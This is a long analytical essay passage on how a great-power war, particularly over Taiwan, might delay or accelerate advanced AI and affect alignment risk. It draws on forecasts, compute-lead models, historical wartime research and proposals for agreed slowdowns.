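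On this argument, humanity has two ways to escape nuclear danger. The first is for trade, education and ties between national elites to gradually make conquest pointless. That seemed to be happening between 1991 and the mid-2010s, but Russia and China then moved back towards one-man rule, and the gains proved fragile. The second is a superhuman AI that could predict events better than any politician and propose settlements that no person would think of. Governments might trust it because it would belong to no nation or faction. On this view, people who want to ban AI should explain how else humanity could escape nuclear danger.

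A reader replied that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war, and that another decade of nuclear risk would be worth accepting for more alignment research during a pause. As a way out, the reader suggested building better institutions, such as improved voting methods and governments that make some use of prediction markets, though these might come too late.

A bigger weakness is that the argument assumes the AI would be aligned. An AI with badly chosen goals would be another danger rather than an impartial adviser, and one that faithfully served a single government would not be impartial either. So even someone who accepts the argument for building AI soon has a strong reason to support alignment work. That person should also regard a war as one of the worst causes of delay, because the survivors might have to live even longer among hostile states without the way out that AI was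 supposed to provide.

Even in peacetime, delay also harms people who are alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a very capable AI might learn to treat. That is some 620 million people over ten years. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without such an AI and 1,400 years with one that works as hoped. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

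When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast improvement soon makes the risk acceptable, and waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist. In a note to the online version, he says he has left out the perspective of reducing existential risk, and that other important factors would also affect the best date. For anyone who gives future generations great weight, lowering the chance of extinction by a few percentage points can justify a much longer wait.

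### Delay by agreement

Companies and governments could also gain time by agreeing to slow down. Dario Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to check this. Companies in democracies would agree on standards and a pace, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

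Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation, including speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI. He still considered stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

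If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the rest of a ten-year delay caused by war would add little. The longer delay would be more useful if Lifland is right, but the war might also ruin the relations needed to reach an agreement once the factories reopened.

Another advantage of an agreement is that people can adjust it as they learn more. Bostrom modelled a developer who repeatedly tests a system while making it safer. The best plan in his model is to release the system early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Negotiators could write such a rule into an agreement, whereas the length of a wartime delay would depend on how long it took to repair the factories, regardless of what researchers had learned by then.

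Agreed slowdowns also have technical and political problems. If companies trained models more slowly while factories kept making chips, a hardware overhang would build up, and anyone who broke the agreement could use it to jump ahead. Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto concluded that a slowdown was unlikely. He notes that President Trump rejected one on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller commitment than a slowdown.

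A war would not be a reasonable substitute for an agreed slowdown, even though an agreement would be difficult to reach. If a war lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by two percentage points, it would save an expected 160 million of the eight billion people now alive, but a nuclear war between great powers could kill several times as many. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would give the two points more weight, but would also have to count the loss of cooperation, which could easily cancel the benefit, and the chance that the war itself led to an existential catastrophe. Believing that a delay would be useful is therefore not a reason to want a war or to provoke one. An agreed slowdown could provide the time without the deaths, and even a small chance of achieving one would be worth pursuing.

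## The view that a war would make alignment harder and more pressing

Extra years before advanced AI help only if people use some of them to make AI safer, and a government fighting for survival may not prioritize that. Some people therefore expect a great-power war to make an AI catastrophe more likely, even if it also delays advanced AI. If they are right, the trustee should fund alignment research sooner because of the war, rather than wait for the factories to reopen.

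### War as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord measures a risk factor by estimating how much lower total existential risk would be without it. He explained the method to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so war contributes one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than he attributes to asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural dangers together.

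Part of the 1.7 points comes from the fear of war and would exist even if no war broke out. Ord expects governments that were sure of peace to cooperate more and build fewer weapons. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he quotes the book's definition of great-power war, which also covers wars between blocs of countries, and in the interview he offered the Cold War as a "cold example".

Leaving that part aside, a simple formula connects Ord's measure to the effect of an actual war:

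F = q × (R₁ − R₀)

where F is the contribution of war to the total risk, q is the chance of a war, R₁ is the risk if there is one and R₀ is the risk if there is not. Ord puts the risk from AI this century at 10%, because he sees a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that they will then lose control of their future. Suppose that ruling out war would cut this risk by a tenth too, to 9%. If the chance of war were one in three, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, a war would raise the risk from AI from 9% to 12%. It would add less if much of the harm comes from tension alone.

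Ord is sceptical of stories in which two separate disasters combine to destroy humanity, since two independent events that each have a one in 100 chance of happening will coincide only once in 10,000. A risk factor does more harm by slightly increasing a large risk than by greatly increasing a small one. Raising a 10% risk from AI by a tenth adds one percentage point, whereas doubling the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic, which Ord puts at one in 10,000, adds a hundredth of a point.

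His estimate is a judgement without a detailed model behind it. In 2022 a forum writer built a model and reached a similar total, a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100. But more than 99% of that risk came from new military technologies in general, and the writer left out the effects of tension on cooperation because their size was too uncertain. The agreement between the two totals is therefore weak evidence of how much a war would add to the danger from misaligned AI.

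### Governments in a hurry

In peacetime, a company decides when its system is ready, and customers, journalists and outside evaluators can object if it is not. In a war, the government might take over the leading developers, or become their most important customer, and set the deadlines. Commanders would weigh another month of testing against the soldiers who might die meanwhile. They might shorten the tests, keep the results from outside critics, and put the system into weapons or command networks, where a mistake would do more damage than in an office.

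Testing matters because a system can perform well in training for the wrong reasons. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes an AI that was trained to pick strawberries but learned to pick the nearest red object. Nobody would notice the error until the AI encountered another red object, such as a pepper. A battlefield is full of situations that developers did not include in training.

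Suppose one new system in five has a serious fault, and full testing catches three quarters of the faults. Developers then release a faulty system 5% of the time. If hurried testing catches only half, the figure rises to 10%. If alignment researchers find a training method that halves the number of faults, it lowers the rate of faulty releases by 2.5 percentage points with full testing and by 5 points with hurried testing. Poor testing therefore makes good training methods more valuable, if the people in charge use them.

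The Harvard International Review article, written when GPT-4 was new, is about rivalry short of war, as is the warning from 80,000 Hours that hostile states may neglect safety. Applying either to open war is an inference, though a natural one.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, offers some historical support. According to Wiblin and colleagues, its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would burn away the oceans. They thought this unlikely, but many feared that their calculations had missed something. As far as anyone knows, nobody told the president. The scientists looked for the danger, which shows that wartime secrecy need not end all concern for safety, but secrecy can leave a decision about everyone's survival to a handful of people.

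A government takeover might also make AI safer in some ways. If the state merged rival companies, they would no longer have to rush products to beat one another, and military security might stop thieves from copying dangerous models. Whether officials would use this freedom to test more carefully would probably depend on how close they thought the enemy was in AI development.

### Secrecy and the end of joint work

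Governments will accept limits on AI only if they can check that their rivals are keeping to them. Checking could involve inspecting data centres, counting advanced chips, or agreeing on tests that every powerful system must pass. In a war, each side would expel the other's inspectors and treat the location of its data centres as a military secret. Scientists who had worked together on standards would lose touch, and some would face prosecution for staying in contact.

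Secrecy also makes a race look closer than it is. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles, so they sped up their own programme. By the early 1960s, it was clear that the United States had been ahead. Harvard International Review warns of a similar cycle in AI, in which an arms race prevents agreements, the lack of agreements makes each side more suspicious, and the suspicion speeds up the race.

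Within each country, classification would keep outside researchers away from the most capable models, and it could stop a developer that discovered a new kind of failure from warning others.

How much cooperation a war would destroy depends on how much there would have been in peace. Hostile governments agreed on important limits during the Cold War, including the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on biological ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which established that ban, had only four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. An earlier treaty even helped prompt Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War, because the programme's founders reasoned that weapons the West wanted to outlaw must be especially good. If the best AI treaty countries could reach in peacetime is one that nobody enforces, a war would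 do little harm by preventing it. A divided world may even have a small advantage, because countries with different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake.

### The lead that pays for safety

A developer can stop to fix a fault and still finish first if the fix takes less time than its lead over its rivals. With a twelve-month lead, it can make a six-month fix and stay ahead, but with a three-month lead it has to choose between the two.

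A LessWrong user calculated how an invasion of Taiwan would affect such a lead. The user started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is ahead of its fictional Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down to deal with misalignment, while in the other it races on and the most advanced systems appear in November 2027. The user estimated that developers could not make a sound case for the safety of such systems until between December 2027 and June 2028, so waiting for one would take one to seven months.

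In May 2025, when the calculation begins, OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold, so without a war they would have equal amounts in January 2031. The invasion leaves both countries with only the chips they make at home, and American companies gain new compute 12 to 18 times more slowly. The American government responds by giving OpenBrain its domestic competitors' compute, making OpenBrain's stock 2.5 times as large. China does the same for DeepCent in May 2026, and in January 2027 somebody steals one of OpenBrain's best models for DeepCent.

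The user then made two assumptions about how progress depends on compute. The first is that better algorithms matter as much as more compute, so progress rises with the square root of compute. OpenBrain would then lead by about eight months after an invasion in November 2026, but by only three months after one in March 2026. The second is that AI systems do most of the research themselves, so progress rises in direct proportion to compute. The two projects would then have used the same total compute by about mid-2028 if the invasion came in March, and several months later if it came in November.

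A three-month lead might be too short to absorb a delay of one to seven months. If neither of two developers were ahead, neither would have time for any delay, even if both found serious faults in their systems.

No invasion happened in March 2026, but the reasoning does not depend on that date. It does assume that DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year after the invasion, even though China also loses Taiwan's chips. If the invasion slowed China's supply in the same proportion as America's, the merged American project would still have three to four times as much compute as the Chinese one in mid-2028. The theft of the model also matters, because the user found that the United States would keep its lead despite the invasion if nobody stole the model and algorithms counted for as much as compute.

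If Lifland is right that the American lead was already too short to make AI very safe, losing that lead would make little difference, because only an agreement could provide enough time. The LessWrong user included a slowdown by both sides among the few outcomes humanity might survive, but a war over Taiwan would be a bad time to negotiate one.

A shorter lead increases the value of alignment methods that are quick to use. Research that cut a six-month fix to two months would make little difference to a developer twelve months ahead, but it might determine whether a developer three months ahead uses the fix. The research would have to be finished before the crisis.

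### Who shapes AI afterwards

An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still do permanent harm if they were the wrong people. The forum commenter who thought that nuclear war would harm humanity mainly in indirect ways described a scenario in which a war with Russia destroys most of NATO's economies, along with their chip supply, while advanced AI is approaching. China then dominates the world, and one dictator's values may shape AI permanently.

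The commenter described the threat to modern democracies as "rerolling" their good features. If those features are partly due to luck, people who rebuilt their institutions after a war might end up with worse ones, just as someone who has rolled a five should expect a lower number on the next roll. But the new institutions can also be better, as they were in West Germany and Japan, which became democracies after 1945.

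The post's author replied that everything depends on how likely such a permanent regime is, and would not have been surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to one through AI this century were below one in a hundred million. The commenter did not consider permanent dictatorship a remote possibility if China's rulers led the development of AI. The writer who modelled great-power war gave an estimate between the two, with a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world after a war and a 1% chance that its rule would then be permanent. The combined chance is one in 10,000, which is thousands of times higher than the post's author suggested, though both numbers are guesses.

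Alignment research would not remove this danger, because a reliable AI would obey a dictator as faithfully as it would obey anyone else, and might even help the dictator stay in power. Someone who worries mainly about who wins the war therefore has more reason to work on keeping the peace, or on limiting what rulers can do with AI, than on alignment. But the winner might also build a misaligned system by accident. The forum user who started the discussion of a world war in 2027 tries to solve alignment problems in public so that developers in any country can use the answers, which would make an accident less likely whoever won.

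### Does war speed up research?

Each of these dangers would be more pressing if a war also brought advanced AI sooner. Economists who have studied the American war effort in the Second World War have reached very different conclusions about its benefits, though people often cite that war as proof that war accelerates technology.

Before the war, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

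Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the OSRD contracts from archives and matched them with patent records. They divided the country into clusters, each made up of one technology in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD research. Then they compared how patenting changed between 1930 and 1970 in clusters with more and less of this funding.

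Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in the clusters that went on to receive OSRD money and those that did not. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war. They soon fell back, but by 1960 they were at ten times the pre-war level. Later government funding helped but does not seem to have been essential, because new firms and inventors kept moving to where others already worked. American invention as a whole also shifted lastingly towards electronics and communications.

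The similar trends before the war make it more likely that the funding caused the growth. But patent counts are only a rough measure of technological progress, and nobody can observe what the same scientists would have invented in peace.

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that the war made American manufacturing less productive. By his estimate, total factor productivity (how much manufacturers produce from a given combination of labour and capital) grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then shrank by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948, or about 9% in all. The decline was steepest during the war itself, and Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, puts it at 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945.

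Factories had to switch abruptly to unfamiliar products, and production kept stopping because materials were scarce and firms hoarded them. Workers became faster at making each product, but much of what they learned was useless once the country stopped making it. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. The cost per bomber falls as factories make B-24s, jumps when they switch to B-29s, then falls again. Someone who looked at only one of the two models would think productivity was rising, even if the economy's productivity was no higher at the end than at the start.

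Such calculations are weakest in how they value weapons, which have no ordinary market price. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also three times as good, the price of bombers had not really risen, and estimated productivity is higher. Field reduces this problem by comparing 1941 with 1948, when the United States made mostly civilian goods, but he acknowledges that the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical.

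These findings are compatible because Gross and Sampat studied invention, while Field studied production. A war can speed up the inventions a government pays for while making factories less efficient and stopping other research. Field (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, found that the war temporarily shut down basic scientific research. Officials might fund alignment work because an unreliable weapon is useless to them, or they might regard work on systems that don't yet exist as basic science that can wait. If they paid for more capable AI and left alignment until later, the war would widen the gap between capabilities and alignment.

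The OSRD's record probably overstates how much a war would speed up AI. The agency brought money to fields that had received little from the government, whereas private companies already spend far more on AI each year than the OSRD spent in the whole war. More money would achieve less if developers were short of chips, electricity or experienced researchers, and a war could make all of these harder to get. A government could still pool the resources of rival companies, but only once. In the Taiwan calculation, pooling gives OpenBrain as much extra compute as nine months of peacetime growth.

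The lasting change of direction that Gross and Sampat found seems more likely to recur with AI. If a war drew AI companies and their staff into weapons work, many might still be doing it decades later.

### Diversion and public fear

A war might also slow the race to advanced AI by drawing people and money away from it. Gross and Sampat point out that governments in the First World War disrupted universities and firms by taking scientists out of their laboratories. A government that expects the fighting to be over within a year wants better drones and defences against cyberattack now. Existing models may be good enough for these, and engineers who adapt them for the army are not building more advanced ones. Alignment researchers would then have more time, unless the army recruited them too.

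This reply is strongest for a short war. In a longer one, a government might pay for research that takes years and could fail, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. The reply also depends on military work and frontier research being separate, but if each new model were clearly better at breaking into enemy computers, the armed forces would want the next one as soon as possible.

Another reply is that a frightened public would demand control over AI, especially after a war in which AI weapons had killed many people. Fear has sometimes made governments more careful. Kennedy and Khrushchev found it so hard to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis that they later set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

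The Covid pandemic is a less encouraging precedent. Before it, Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. He now thinks such unity lasts only a few months before people divide along the usual national and political lines. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Scientists also went on making viruses more dangerous in laboratories, even though a laboratory leak may have caused the pandemic. If a war produced a similar few months of agreement about AI, governments could adopt safety standards that researchers had already written and tested, but they would have little time to develop new ones.

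## How likely a great-power war is before advanced AI

A great-power war can delay or prevent advanced AI only if it starts before anyone has built advanced AI. If people build it in 2035 and the great powers go to war in 2060, the war comes too late to give alignment researchers extra time. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that war comes first. The chance of a war this century is a different figure, because it includes wars that would start after advanced AI is built.

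### A race between two events

The simplest calculation gives each event a *hazard*, the chance per year that it happens if it has not happened already. Let w be the hazard of great-power war and a the hazard of advanced AI. If both stay constant and neither event affects the other, then

P(war first) = w / (w + a)

In any short period before either has happened, the chance of a great-power war is proportional to w, and the chance of advanced AI arriving is proportional to a. War's share of the combined chance, w/(w + a), is the same in every period, so it is also the overall chance that war comes first.

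With a war hazard of 1% a year and an AI hazard of 10% a year, the chance that war comes first is 1/11, or about 9%. With an AI hazard of 3%, it is 25%. So two people who agree about the danger of war can disagree about how likely it is to come first, because one of them expects AI later. Much of the gap between 9% and 25% comes from wars more than ten years away. The chance that a war breaks out within ten years and before advanced AI is about 6% with the 10% AI hazard and 8% with the 3% hazard.

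The hazard of advanced AI is unlikely to be constant, since it depends on how far researchers have got. A more general formula allows for any forecast:

P(war first) = 1 − E[e^(−wT)]

where T is the number of years until advanced AI and E is the average over all the dates that the forecaster thinks possible. When the answer is small, it is close to w multiplied by the average wait. Suppose one forecaster is sure that advanced AI will arrive in ten years, while another thinks there is a 60% chance that it will take five years and a 40% chance that it will take fifty. The second forecaster's median date is earlier, but at a war hazard of 1% that forecaster should put the chance of war coming first at 19%, against 10% for the first. A small chance of a very long wait can matter more than the median.

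### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

In 2022, casens asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* Manifold's play-money market, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, follows the Metaculus question. The criterion, as quoted by a Manifold trader, is that China sends at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule.

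*Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) reported the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Traders had staked almost $26 million on that question. *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (TradingPedia, 2026) reported Polymarket's odds of an invasion by the end of 2027, on which traders had staked less than $1 million.

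| Forecast | Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Invasion by 2028, 2030, 2035 | 20%, 30%, 41% |
| Metaculus, question by casens | November 2025 | Invasion by 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus, related question | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade by 2030, 2035 | 40%, 70% |
| Manifold | By April 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 35% |
| Polymarket, in dnoticias.pt | May 2026 | Invasion during 2026 | 7% |
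| Polymarket, in TradingPedia | June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 15.5% |

On Metaculus, "by 2028" means before January 1, 2028, the same deadline as Polymarket's. As of November 2025, 886 people had submitted forecasts on the site's invasion question, but only 90 had done so on its blockade question.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, quotes Manifold odds of an invasion of Taiwan of 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the 22% a little high and had bet against it. Polymarket's later figure for the 2027 deadline is lower, though part of the difference may just be that months had passed without an invasion.

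None of these questions is about whether the United States would fight, so not every invasion or blockade they cover would be a great-power war. The war between the United States and Iran, which had lasted four months by mid-June 2026, is not one either, because Iran is not a great power.

Polymarket's 15.5% corresponds to a hazard of about 11% a year, and Metaculus's 10% corresponds to about 5%. If we assume, only for illustration, that the United States would join in half of all cases, the hazard of a great-power war over Taiwan would be between 2.5% and 5.5% a year. If the hazard for advanced AI is 10% a year, the chance that such a war would come first is between 20% and 35%.

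That calculation probably overstates the danger, because it projects the risk of the next year or two into the distant future. In July 2025, the Metaculus forecasts implied a risk of about 8.6% a year in 2026 and 2027, but only 3.4% a year from 2030 to 2034. Markets can also overprice unlikely events, since traders earn little by tying up their money for eighteen months to bet against them.

Experts have made much more confident predictions, some of them badly wrong. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of forecasts, records that the former US national security adviser Robert O'Brien warned in 2021, and again in 2023, of an invasion within two years. Both deadlines passed without one. In 2022, the American scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro said China was certain to use force in some form by 2027. O'Brien's errors are a reason to distrust exact dates, but five years without an invasion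 are weak evidence that the danger is small. Even if the risk were 5% a year, there would be a 77% chance of no invasion in five years.

### When advanced AI might arrive

AI forecasts differ at least as widely, partly because they concern different milestones. In an August 2025 Lawfare article, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick reported that many American policymakers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within a few years. The article defines AGI loosely as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a range of tasks. The LessWrong post discusses a more demanding milestone, superintelligence, and notes that some *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median dates for it into the 2030s. Their models still gave it a substantial chance of arriving before 2030.

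At the sceptical end, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Advanced AI could exist well before that, since a system might do most intellectual work and still be too expensive to replace most workers. There is therefore more time for a war to start before this stricter milestone than before advanced AI.

The next table gives the chance that a great-power war comes before advanced AI, for three median waits for advanced AI and three war hazards. The calculation uses a constant AI hazard that produces the stated median.

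| Median wait for advanced AI | War hazard 1% | War hazard 2.5% | War hazard 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| 10 years | 13% | 27% | 42% |
| 25 years | 27% | 47% | 64% |

The hazards of 2.5% and 5% are more plausible if great-power war is defined broadly enough to include limited fighting over Taiwan. For a war that destroys cities, even 1% may be too high. The trustee should not combine a probability from the right-hand column with the consequences of a nuclear war.

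### The estimate for 2043

Few AI forecasts explicitly account for war. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* does so by estimating the probability that each required step succeeds and that each potential disaster is avoided, then multiplying these probabilities together. It puts the chance of developing the necessary algorithms in time at 60%, and the chance that war does not derail progress at 70%.

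The second figure comes from a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a chance of about 75% that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war causes such a delay, and so a 70% chance that it doesn't. A 40% chance of war over nineteen and a half years is a risk of about 2.6% a year, close to the bottom of the range estimated above for a war over Taiwan. Much of the paper's evidence on war dates from 2021 to 2023, so this agreement is weak evidence about the risk today.

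War is not the main reason for the low total. Without the war factor, a 1% estimate would rise to only 1.4%. The factor also depends heavily on the deadline. A war that delayed transformative AGI from 2035 to 2040 would not count as derailing it, but one that delayed it from 2041 to 2044 would. The paper recommends lower odds of derailment to anyone who thinks AGI is only five to ten years away. At the rate its estimate implies, the chance of a severe war would be 12% over five years and 23% over ten.

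Critics objected mainly to the multiplication. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. One of those steps is an enormous expansion of chip production, and a reader pointed out that Taiwan would matter much less in a world that had achieved it. If that lowered the chance that a war derails AI from 75% to 40%, the war factor would rise from 0.70 to 0.84. This would raise the final estimate by only a fifth, but if ten factors each rose by a fifth for similar reasons, the estimate would be about six times higher.

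Another reader asked what the 60% for algorithms was a probability of, since later factors seemed to count some of the same difficulties again. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 *more* likely. The commenter thought the chance would be higher if the war began by about 2030 and near zero if it began in 2041.

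The paper's reply to the charge that it ignored such connections was that its estimates did condition on earlier success, but only on the technology that would exist along the way, which might include better narrow AI or human-level AI that is still expensive. The reply also said that neither was likely to make factories and power stations dramatically faster to build. This is a reasonable defence of the estimate for chip production, but it does not answer the point about Taiwan, which concerns where the factories would be rather than how fast people could build them.

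### AI as a cause of war

All these calculations treat war and AI as independent, but progress in AI could make war more likely. Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that the danger of all-out war will rise as AI takes over scientific and technological research, because military technology will then change much faster. He distinguishes two ways peace could fail. In *fundamental instability*, there is no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping. In *failure to navigate*, such an arrangement exists, but leaders fail to recognise it, distrust it, or hold out for a better one.

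He builds on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight. War is wasteful, so there should always be some bargain that both sides prefer to war. They may still fail to reach it because they cannot trust each other to keep it, because each has secret information about its own strength, or, more rarely, because they cannot divide what is in dispute.

Trust is the hardest of these problems when one side is about to pull far ahead. Suppose a state that is behind in AI has a 40% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. War is then worth 0.3 of the stakes to the weaker state and 0.5 to the stronger one, so both would prefer a deal that gave the weaker state 0.35 and the stronger one 0.65. But after the stronger state's AI breakthrough, the weaker state would have almost no chance of winning a war, and the stronger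 one could take back the 0.35. If the weaker state expects this, it will attack now. Cotton-Barratt adds that the stronger state might also strike first if new weapons favoured the attacker.

Secrecy would add to the danger, because a government might wrongly believe that a rival was close to a breakthrough and start a war over it. Leaders would have little time to understand each new technology, and some might hope that AI would let them stay in power without public support. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI could eventually help to keep the peace, for example by inspecting weapons without revealing other secrets, but he expects the danger to rise before governments trust such tools. He would also like governments to reach an early agreement on how to share power over AI, so that no state sees war as its best option.

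Someone with no idea whether AI would make war more or less likely should still be worried. Cotton-Barratt considers a case where a tenfold increase in the risk is as likely as a tenfold decrease. If the current risk is 1% a year, it would become either 10% or 0.1%, which average about 5%.

Taiwan could be where AI first leads to war. People have long hoped that its chip industry would act as a "silicon shield" and deter a Chinese invasion, because an invasion would cut off chips that China needed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that American export controls have weakened this protection. China can no longer freely buy the best chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, so it would lose less if production stopped, while American AI companies would lose their main supply.

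The incentive may also be temporary. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but they still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, which turns them into finished components. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. China would therefore gain more by cutting off the supply before 2030 than after.

Governments might also attack AI projects directly. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. The sabotage would begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to bombing data centres. The three call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with mutually assured destruction, and hope the threat would deter any state from seeking dominance.

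The analogy is imperfect, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the AI is finished. A government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence how close its rival was to finishing, so it could strike over a false alarm or too late to matter. The rival might also treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war. So the threat of sabotage could slow the race to advanced AI and still make a great-power war more likely.

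### Why such a war would come late

If progress in AI causes a war, the war is most likely to start when advanced AI already looks close. Suppose advanced AI would arrive in ten years, and the risk of war is 1% a year for the first eight years and 10% a year for the last two. The chance that a war begins in the first eight years is about 8%, and the chance that one first begins in the last two is about 18%, so more than two thirds of the total risk falls in the last two years.

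If a war broke out then, the leading developers would already have powerful models, large stocks of chips and a good idea of what to build next. The war might still delay them, but the alignment problem would already be near. The outbreak would also be evidence that at least one government thought it was near. Someone who had put off alignment work because a war might provide more time would have lost eight years of work before finding out whether it did.

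However, governments act on what they believe, and they may be wrong about how close advanced AI is. If China attacked before 2030 to exploit American dependence on Taiwan, and advanced AI turned out to be twenty years away, expectations about AI would have caused a war long before advanced AI arrived.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war might come early for reasons that have little to do with AI. China has built special barges for landing troops and modified civilian ferries for military use. Its leaders may think they should act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country, and Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the post appeared, may want unification to be his legacy. When many forecasters expected an explosion in AI progress around 2027, there was little time for an unrelated war to come first. Forecasts with later dates leave several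 more years in which one could.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter more than chips in any decision to invade Taiwan. China expects its armed forces to be ready by 2027, the year of a Communist Party congress that may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. But China also has reasons to wait. Its economy is fragile, its forces have little combat experience, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about their readiness. China's leaders may also think the excitement about AGI is exaggerated.

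A reader of the LessWrong post added that forecasters seldom consider what Taiwan might do to deter an attack. Taiwan has long-range cruise missiles and ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until the late 1980s. Another reader replied that reviving the programme would be more likely to provoke a war than prevent one.

A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI could still come to involve it. The post suggests that leaders could become convinced of AI's importance during the fighting, and then start secret crash programmes or attack each other's data centres.

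The author also complains that AI forecasters rarely mention war unless AI causes it. In *AI 2027*, for example, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to the American lead in compute. It can be reasonable to leave other wars out of a model, but the author thinks forecasters should say when they do this and estimate how likely those wars are. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a date assumes peace. The formula should use the peacetime AI hazard, and anyone who takes the hazard from a forecast that already allows for delays caused by war will count the war twice.

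## How far a conventional war would set AI back

If a great-power war came before advanced AI and stayed conventional, most researchers, power stations and data centres outside the war zone would probably survive. AI development would slow mainly because of a shortage of new chips, especially if the war was fought over Taiwan.

### From design to data centre

Several companies take part in making an AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia plans the circuit with specialised software and sends the plan to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds the circuit on a disc of silicon (a *wafer*) in a factory called a *fab*, using hundreds of steps. In the most delicate steps, a lithography machine bounces light off a patterned plate (a *photomask*) to print details far too small to see. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines.

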